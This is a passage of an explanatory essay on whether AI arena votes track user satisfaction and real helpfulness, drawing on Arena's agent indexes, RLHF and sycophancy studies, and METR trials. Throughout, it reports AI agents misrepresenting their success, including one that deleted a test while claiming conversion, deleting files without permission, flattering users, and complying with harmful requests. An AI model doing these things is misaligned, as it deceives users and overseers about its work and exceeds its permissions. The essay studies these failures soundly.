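Arena chooses the main model for each session at random, so no model gets more than its share of easy jobs or patient users except by chance. For each signal, a model's score is then

effect = average result with this model − average result across all models

If praise outnumbered complaints in 60% of one model's tasks, compared with 52% of tasks on average, the model would score +8 percentage points on that signal. The final score averages the effects for the different signals.

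This measure is closer to satisfaction than a vote is, because users judge one piece of work against their own requirements, often after several exchanges. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu et al., 2026), co-written by Arena's founders, reports that people in such sessions inspect the agent's work and accept it or ask for changes depending on whether it meets their needs. But the published effect is still relative, like an Arena rating, so Arena would have to publish the underlying percentages to show whether people are becoming more satisfied.

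Users' behaviour can also be a misleading sign of satisfaction. Some give up without complaining, and a polite user may write "thanks" before opening the file. Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete. Users may praise that work until they discover the gap, so their mood at the end of a session is a poor guide to such failures. In October 2026, Arena (2026) introduced a separate index of these failures, based on 90,000 sessions. The failures included agents deleting files without permission and claiming to have made checks they never made.

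Rankings based on behaviour can differ greatly from those based on votes. On 22 November 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first, 107 points ahead of the next model, while the vote-based text leaderboard put it eighth. OpenAI's models took six of the top 15 places in the index but none on the text leaderboard. However, the index covers programming jobs and the text leaderboard covers chat, so the difference between them may not be due only to how they rank models. Arena could compare votes with behaviour more directly by collecting both on the same tasks.

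The index also reports time and cost, which matter more to some users than to others. The median coding task took an hour and cost $33.11 with Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 17 minutes and $2.17 with Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked seventh. A programmer who has to wait for the result and pay for it might reasonably be more satisfied with Gemini 4 Carbon.

### What people use, and what they leave

If arena ratings reflected satisfaction, we might expect people to move towards highly rated products. In the main sample of Awan and colleagues' survey, 67% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past six months, 48% Gemini, 25% Claude, 24% DeepSeek, 15% Grok, 13% Mistral and 12% Llama. These shares have a rank correlation of 0.95 with the Arena ranks above, which is higher than the correlation between satisfaction and Arena rank.

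This doesn't show that people choose products because the models answer well. A company with a large budget can train a better model, advertise it and offer it to existing customers, so its rating and its number of users tend to rise together. Rank also doesn't explain how much people use a product. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all had a model in joint first place, but ChatGPT had almost three times as many users as Claude.

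People's reasons for choosing a product suggest why Arena ratings may differ from what users say about it. Users rated the importance of nine reasons from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's users rated its interface highest, at 4.06, compared with 3.55 for the quality of its answers. DeepSeek's users rated recommendations from others highest, at 4.02, and Grok's users rated its more permissive content rules highest. For Claude, the top reasons were suitability for work (3.84) and the quality of the answers (3.80). Arena ratings could reflect the quality of the answers, but they are unlikely to reflect the interface or recommendations from others.

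A single overall rating also cannot match the order of popularity in every market, because different markets have different favourites. Awan and colleagues cite an early-2025 survey by Rethink Priorities of nearly 2,000 American technology workers, 82% of whom used ChatGPT, 29% Gemini and 16% Claude. They also cite a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which found that Claude's maker, Anthropic, had overtaken OpenAI among businesses.

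There is less data on switching. Of the 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 came from ChatGPT, as did 18 of the 21 who had switched to Gemini. These counts aren't good evidence of dissatisfaction with ChatGPT, because so many people start with it that most switchers would come from there even if users left every product at the same rate. When asked about a 25% price rise, 44% of ChatGPT's paying users said they would keep their plan and 20% said they would move to a competitor. These are only stated intentions, and people often stay with a service they have said they would leave.

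Scale AI's app offers a more direct comparison, because people there vote on models and also choose which one to talk to. GPT-4.1 was by far the most used, although GPT-5 Chat was rated 44 points higher and would win 56% of battles between them. People may have kept using GPT-4.1 because it was there first, it was fast, or they had never tried GPT-5 Chat. They may also have found the advantage in each answer too small to justify switching.

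None of these surveys and arenas links a person's votes to the same person's later satisfaction with a product. Awan and colleagues suggest a similar study for future work, which would follow one group of users over time and compare changes in their satisfaction with changes in Arena ratings. That would show whether the two move together, but the cause would remain unclear because so many other things change when a company updates its product.

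An experiment could test whether blind votes predict satisfaction when the app and price are the same. Researchers would first collect enough blind votes from each participant to establish which of two models that person prefers. They would then give half the participants the model they preferred for a month and the other half the model they rejected. If the first group ended the month more satisfied, the votes would have predicted something users care about. An app like Scale's already has most of what this experiment would require.

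## Whether the preferred answer is the helpful one

People who stayed satisfied for a month with the models they voted for might still not be better off, because they could be relying on a mistake like the one in the café owner's lease summary.

There are at least three ways an answer can win a user's vote without helping her. It may contain an error that she would mind but doesn't notice. She may see the answer accurately and enjoy it but be worse off for it, as when a chatbot flatters her. Or she may judge the answer fairly but misjudge how much it helped, because she never finds out how she would have done without it. More time to check would help users catch some hidden errors but would do little about flattery, and only comparing users' results with and without the answer can show whether it helped as much as they thought.

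### Errors that get past the reader

Training on human preferences can make hidden errors more common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly. If people often approve wrong answers that look right, the chatbot may learn to write more of them.

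Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their judgments with the known solutions. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs.

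Approval can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If people approve every correct answer and 40% of the wrong ones, they approve 76 answers. If training raises that 40% to 64%, they approve about 86, though the model still gets only 60 right.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reviewed the experiment's code and reported bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they no longer found the effect. Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It matters less for the simpler finding that people given a few minutes to check answers accept many wrong ones, which they also did before the training.

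Arena voters also have an advantage over these participants because they see two answers. If the answers disagree, at least one must be wrong, and the voter knows to look more closely. In the mathematics battles that Jung and colleagues graded, voters chose the correct answer 74% of the time when only one was correct. That accuracy is enough to put models in the right order. Suppose model A alone is right in 32% of battles, model B alone is right in 8%, and voters split evenly on the rest. Perfect voters would give A 62% of the votes and a lead of 85 points. Voters who are right 74% of the time would give A 56% and a lead of about 40 points.

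This defence works less well when the answer is a long piece of work. Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. A programmer who ran ten sessions every working day would meet about one such case a week. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, with a tick beside the claim, although it had deleted a test that it couldn't convert. The user could find the missing test only by comparing the old files with the new ones.

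### Better charts or better statistics

Data analysis is a good subject for studying such errors because a report can look thorough and still draw the wrong conclusion. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena where users submit a question with their own data and receive two complete reports from anonymous models. The average PDF report has 13 pages and about 3,200 words. Users must choose one of the two and can tick reasons for their choice. The researchers also recorded how long each model worked and what its report contained.

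Over four months, 779 people cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first, 133 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, so voters would be expected to prefer it to Sol 68% of the time. Among the 1,751 votes with reasons, people ticked "more complete" in 60.9%, "more accurate" in 48.5% and "better charts" in 31.8%, but "faster" in only 11.1%.

The ranking depended on the reasons voters gave. GPT-5.6 Sol led when Sun and colleagues counted only the votes that cited accuracy, while Claude Opus 5 led on completeness and charts. Someone who cares most about accuracy might therefore prefer the model in second place overall. But voters who ticked "more accurate" were giving their impression, and may not have checked any of the numbers.

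Sun and colleagues then estimated how much each measurable feature mattered when the models and the other features were the same. A report with one standard deviation more figures had 1.68 times the odds of winning, or a 63% chance against an otherwise equal report. The odds were 1.59 times as high for a longer running time and 1.58 times as high for more tables. Extra words made no clear difference. People probably don't enjoy the longer wait, since when users stopped a slow run after its rival had finished, they did so within ten minutes 80.6% of the time. More likely, longer runs go with deeper analysis, which page and figure counts only partly capture.

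To see what people might be missing, the researchers gave 500 of the comparisons to three AI judges. Each judge agreed with the human voter 66% to 67% of the time. The table shows how often people and judges chose the report with a given advantage, excluding pairs where the two reports were equal in that respect.

| The chosen report | People | Average of three AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Had more figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
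| Had more pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Took less time | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| Involved more use of tools, such as running code | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| Was more correct, when the other had better figures | 40.5% | 74.8% |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who treats votes as a measure of helpfulness. In pairs where the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct, people chose the more correct report less than half the time.

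In one of these comparisons, a user asked for a survival analysis, which estimates how long it takes until an event such as a death or a cancelled subscription. All three judges preferred the same report. Two explained that it dealt properly with cases whose outcome was still unknown when the data ended, and didn't treat a failure to find a difference between groups as evidence that the groups are the same. The user chose the other report, which had better charts. A person who relied on it might wrongly conclude that two treatments work equally well.

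There are only 37 such pairs, so the true share for people could be from about 26% to 57%. We can't rule out that people chose between these reports as if correctness made no difference, or that they slightly favoured the more correct one. The judges also had an unfair advantage, because they decided which report was more correct and then chose between the same two reports. No statistician checked whether they were right. Each judge disagreed with voters in more than 160 comparisons, so these 37 pairs can explain less than a quarter of the disagreement. The rest must come from other differences in what people and judges value, or from inconsistency.

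### Answers that people like and are worse for

A reader can't correct for flattery by reading more carefully, because the flattery is part of what they like. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 chatbots with people who gave advice on the same problems. The chatbots endorsed users' actions 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

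The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a chatbot's response. In the other, they talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers randomly gave each person either a sycophantic chatbot or one more likely to disagree.

In the conversations about real conflicts, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

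Some participants must have been in the right, so refusing to apologise wasn't always a mistake. But because participants were assigned to chatbots at random, each group should have had about as many people in the right. The difference in their confidence therefore came from the chatbot, not from who was at fault. The experiment did measure intentions just after a conversation, so it doesn't show how many people went on to apologise, or whether they were glad of it later.

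The participants also saw only one chatbot, whereas an arena voter might see a candid answer beside a flattering one. Seeing both could make the flattery easier to recognise or make the candid answer seem cold, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test this. Most arena prompts also don't concern personal conflicts. The results therefore cast more doubt on satisfaction as a measure of helpfulness than on arena votes in particular, since participants had used the chatbot for something they cared about and still rated it higher for advice that may have harmed them.

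OpenAI had met the same problem in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that praised users and agreed with them too readily, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believed this had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

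OpenAI's automatic evaluations before the release were positive, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the favourable results from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

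These users were using the product in the ordinary way, not visiting a comparison site, so a more realistic sample wouldn't have solved the problem. But users also complained once the update reached everyone. People who see a hundred compliments and talk to others about them can recognise flattery that pleased them the first few times, which is a reason to ask users again after a few weeks. The complaints are less reassuring about milder flattery, which may never annoy anyone enough to complain.

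AI agents have a related weakness, which Arena calls "bluster". Arena found that when agents disagree with a user, their firmness is usually only in their tone, and they rarely hold their ground if the user insists. A user who is wrong can therefore usually get her way by insisting, and she may well approve the result.

### Feeling helped

In programming, researchers can compare what people like with what they achieve, because they can time the work and test the code. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues asked 243 programmers to solve coding tasks. Some worked alone, and the others used one of seven language models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers measured how many tasks people finished and how long each took. As a sign of preference, they recorded how often people accepted a suggestion or copied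 code from the chat.

Models with higher benchmark scores made programmers more productive, though large differences in scores led to smaller differences in productivity. But programmers' preferences didn't correlate with their performance, and a tool whose suggestions they accepted more often didn't reliably help them finish more tasks.

Accepting a suggestion is a rough measure of preference. A programmer may accept flawed code because correcting it is quicker than starting from scratch, or ignore a suggestion that gave her an idea. Seven models are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The study shows that acceptance is a poor substitute for measuring the work, but a programmer who tried two models for a week might still know which one helped her more.

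*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) suggests that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In this trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

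For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it and later thought they had needed 80, but they actually needed 119. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because there were only 16 developers (the 95% interval is 2% to 39%), but even a 2% slowdown is far from the speedup they believed they had. They were experts working on familiar code and had just done the tasks, so they should have been unusually good judges of their own speed.

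The slowdown finding is out of date. METR reported in February 2026 that developers from the first trial who joined a second one took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR warned that both figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some didn't join and others left out the tasks for which they most wanted it. Models have improved a great deal since then.

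Faster models don't remove the gap between what the developers felt and what METR measured. If AI now saves people 40% of their time and they believe it saves 60%, they will be right to use it but may still choose the wrong tool. Speed is only one benefit, though, and a developer may reasonably prefer a slower method that is less tiring or leaves her free to answer messages while the agent works. If that was what the developers in the first trial enjoyed, they had good reason to like AI even though they misjudged the time.

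### What users know that experts don't

In all these comparisons, someone other than the user decides what counts as help. The researchers had good reasons for choosing correct answers, repaired relationships and working time. But users often have aims they haven't stated in the prompt. The café owner most wanted to know what it would cost to leave her lease early. A lawyer checking the two summaries for accuracy would have caught the wrong notice period but might not have noticed that her main question had gone unanswered.

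In *DSArena*, Sun and colleagues give examples of good work that a fixed marking scheme could easily miss. For a question about health spending, the winning report included separate models for individual countries and a search for nonlinear relationships, as well as one model fitted to all the countries together. An answer key with a single expected number would give no credit for these additions. Sun and colleagues also argue that people analysing their own problems often want to find the main results quickly, and that good charts help them do so. An AI judge that rewards every stated limitation may undervalue a report that is easier to use.

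Replacing voters with AI judges brings in other preferences, too. Arena reported in September 2026 that language models choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. In *DSArena*, the three AI judges' rankings correlated at only 0.46 to 0.64 with the ranking from human votes on the same comparisons. A developer who switched from voters to judges would therefore be aiming for something different, though the correlations don't show which ranking is better.

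Some evidence also suggests that people reward software that works. In November 2026, Arena described a method in which AI agents test an application by using it and clicking its buttons, instead of judging it by its appearance. Models trained only on the results of these tests gained 50 Arena points, enough to win 57% of battles against a model that was previously their equal. Voters must have noticed at least some of the improvement in how the applications behaved, since that is what the training rewarded, though an agent that clicks through a page may also reward a clear layout.

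Preference is most useful as evidence of helpfulness when the user can see whether the answer works and knows what she wanted it for. A web page she has just tried meets both conditions. A survival analysis may meet only the second, and advice about a quarrel meets neither if she wants to hear that she was right. Chen and colleagues recommend asking voters whether each answer was acceptable. Arenas could also have someone check a sample of the factual claims.

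### What Arena has added to votes

In 2026, Arena began publishing measures that don't depend only on which answer people prefer. In July it introduced a leaderboard that also takes account of factual accuracy, for both ordinary chat and search. This directly addresses errors that voters can't see, but not true answers that leave out what the user needed.

The larger change was Agent Arena, which ranks agents by what happens while they work for a user. Two of its original signals don't depend on the user's opinion. One counts how many more commands an agent needs after a failure before one succeeds, with an extra penalty if it gives up. The other records whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist. Arena also gives more weight to recent sessions.

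In the first ranking, in June 2026, GPT 5.5 led with an average effect of 10.7 percentage points, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 9.5. By 13 August, Arena (2026) had results from 1,793,983 sessions, and Claude Opus 5 scored 12.2 points and cost $1.78 per task. These scores are relative, so the rise doesn't show that agents became more helpful.

The average also depends on a choice about how much each signal matters. Suppose one model raises the share of tasks that users approve by 10 points, and another reduces the share of tasks in which the agent makes up a tool by 10 points. If they are otherwise average, both score +2 across the five signals. Users might never notice the second improvement if the agent was already recovering from the error and finishing the job, but a company that runs thousands of unattended tasks might care about it more than about approval.

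Arena's later coding index shows how much this choice can affect a ranking. The November version uses four signals: task completion, praise and complaints, steerability, and reliability with commands. Arena also publishes the ranking by task completion alone. All the models in this table ran at their highest settings.

| Model | Coding Index | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 |
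| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 1,334 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,329 | 1,346 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,327 | 1,303 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,279 | 1,298 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is 158 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the index but eight points behind it on task completion, so its lead must come from the other three signals. It may be more pleasant to work with, follow corrections better or make fewer failed commands, all of which have some value. But a reader who uses the index to find the agent that gets the most work done would choose the wrong model, or at least pay much more for no gain, since the median task cost $33.11 with Fable and $8.38 with Sonnet.

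### Agents that claim too much

Arena found that most people begin by handing over a whole job instead of asking for advice, so they see the result without following each step. If a request has several parts, agents usually attempt them all, and the most common fault is leaving one unfinished. Arena calls it "bluffing" when an agent presents such work as complete. A user who believes the agent will probably press "approve", and the session will count in the agent's favour.

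Arena has a separate index of such failures, the Alignment Index, where "alignment" means that an agent acts as its user intends. According to IT之家, the index covers three kinds of failure: taking actions nobody asked for, attributing a statement or fact to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

Arena compared 27 models and found that newer generations did better. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. In the preliminary ranking that IT之家 reported, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. A version of Claude Fable then led the Coding Index in November. The two lists may involve different versions, but the results suggest that the agent that users respond to best isn't always the one that describes its work most accurately.

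Even 90,000 sessions give limited precision for rare failures. Divided equally, they come to about 3,300 per model. If an agent misrepresented its success in 2% of its sessions, the rate Zhang found among coding agents, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point. That is precise enough to distinguish agents with very different rates, but not to reliably separate 2.0% from 2.3%.

Identifying each kind of failure also takes judgment. Suppose the café owner asks an agent to tidy her folder of supplier documents, and it deletes last year's price lists. Whether she authorised that depends on what she meant by "tidy", which the record of the session may not show. A false claim of completion is easier to identify, but a person or program still has to open the files and decide whether the work meets the request. Missing one of five tables is obviously a failure, but writing a shorter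 conclusion than the user hoped for probably isn't.

Arena has also begun to test requests that an agent should refuse. User satisfaction is no guide here, because a person who wants help with a scam will be pleased to get it even though the scam harms someone else. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports on Arena's first safety ranking, published on 3 December. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to 15 models whose parameters anyone can download, in an isolated environment without internet access. Other AI models then judged whether the agent had helped.

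The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. On average, they complied at least once in five attempts with 28.8% of the requests, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash did so with 68.3%. If MiniMax's model had a 44.2% chance of complying with every request on each attempt, its figure would have been about 95%. It must therefore have consistently refused some requests and accepted others much more than 44.2% of the time.

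An agent's final answer could also be misleading. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before finally refusing. A voter who saw only the refusal would have thought the agent had done nothing. Arena calls the ranking a preview and has not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini in the same way. AI models do the grading, so the results also depend on how well those models can tell real help from a useless attempt.
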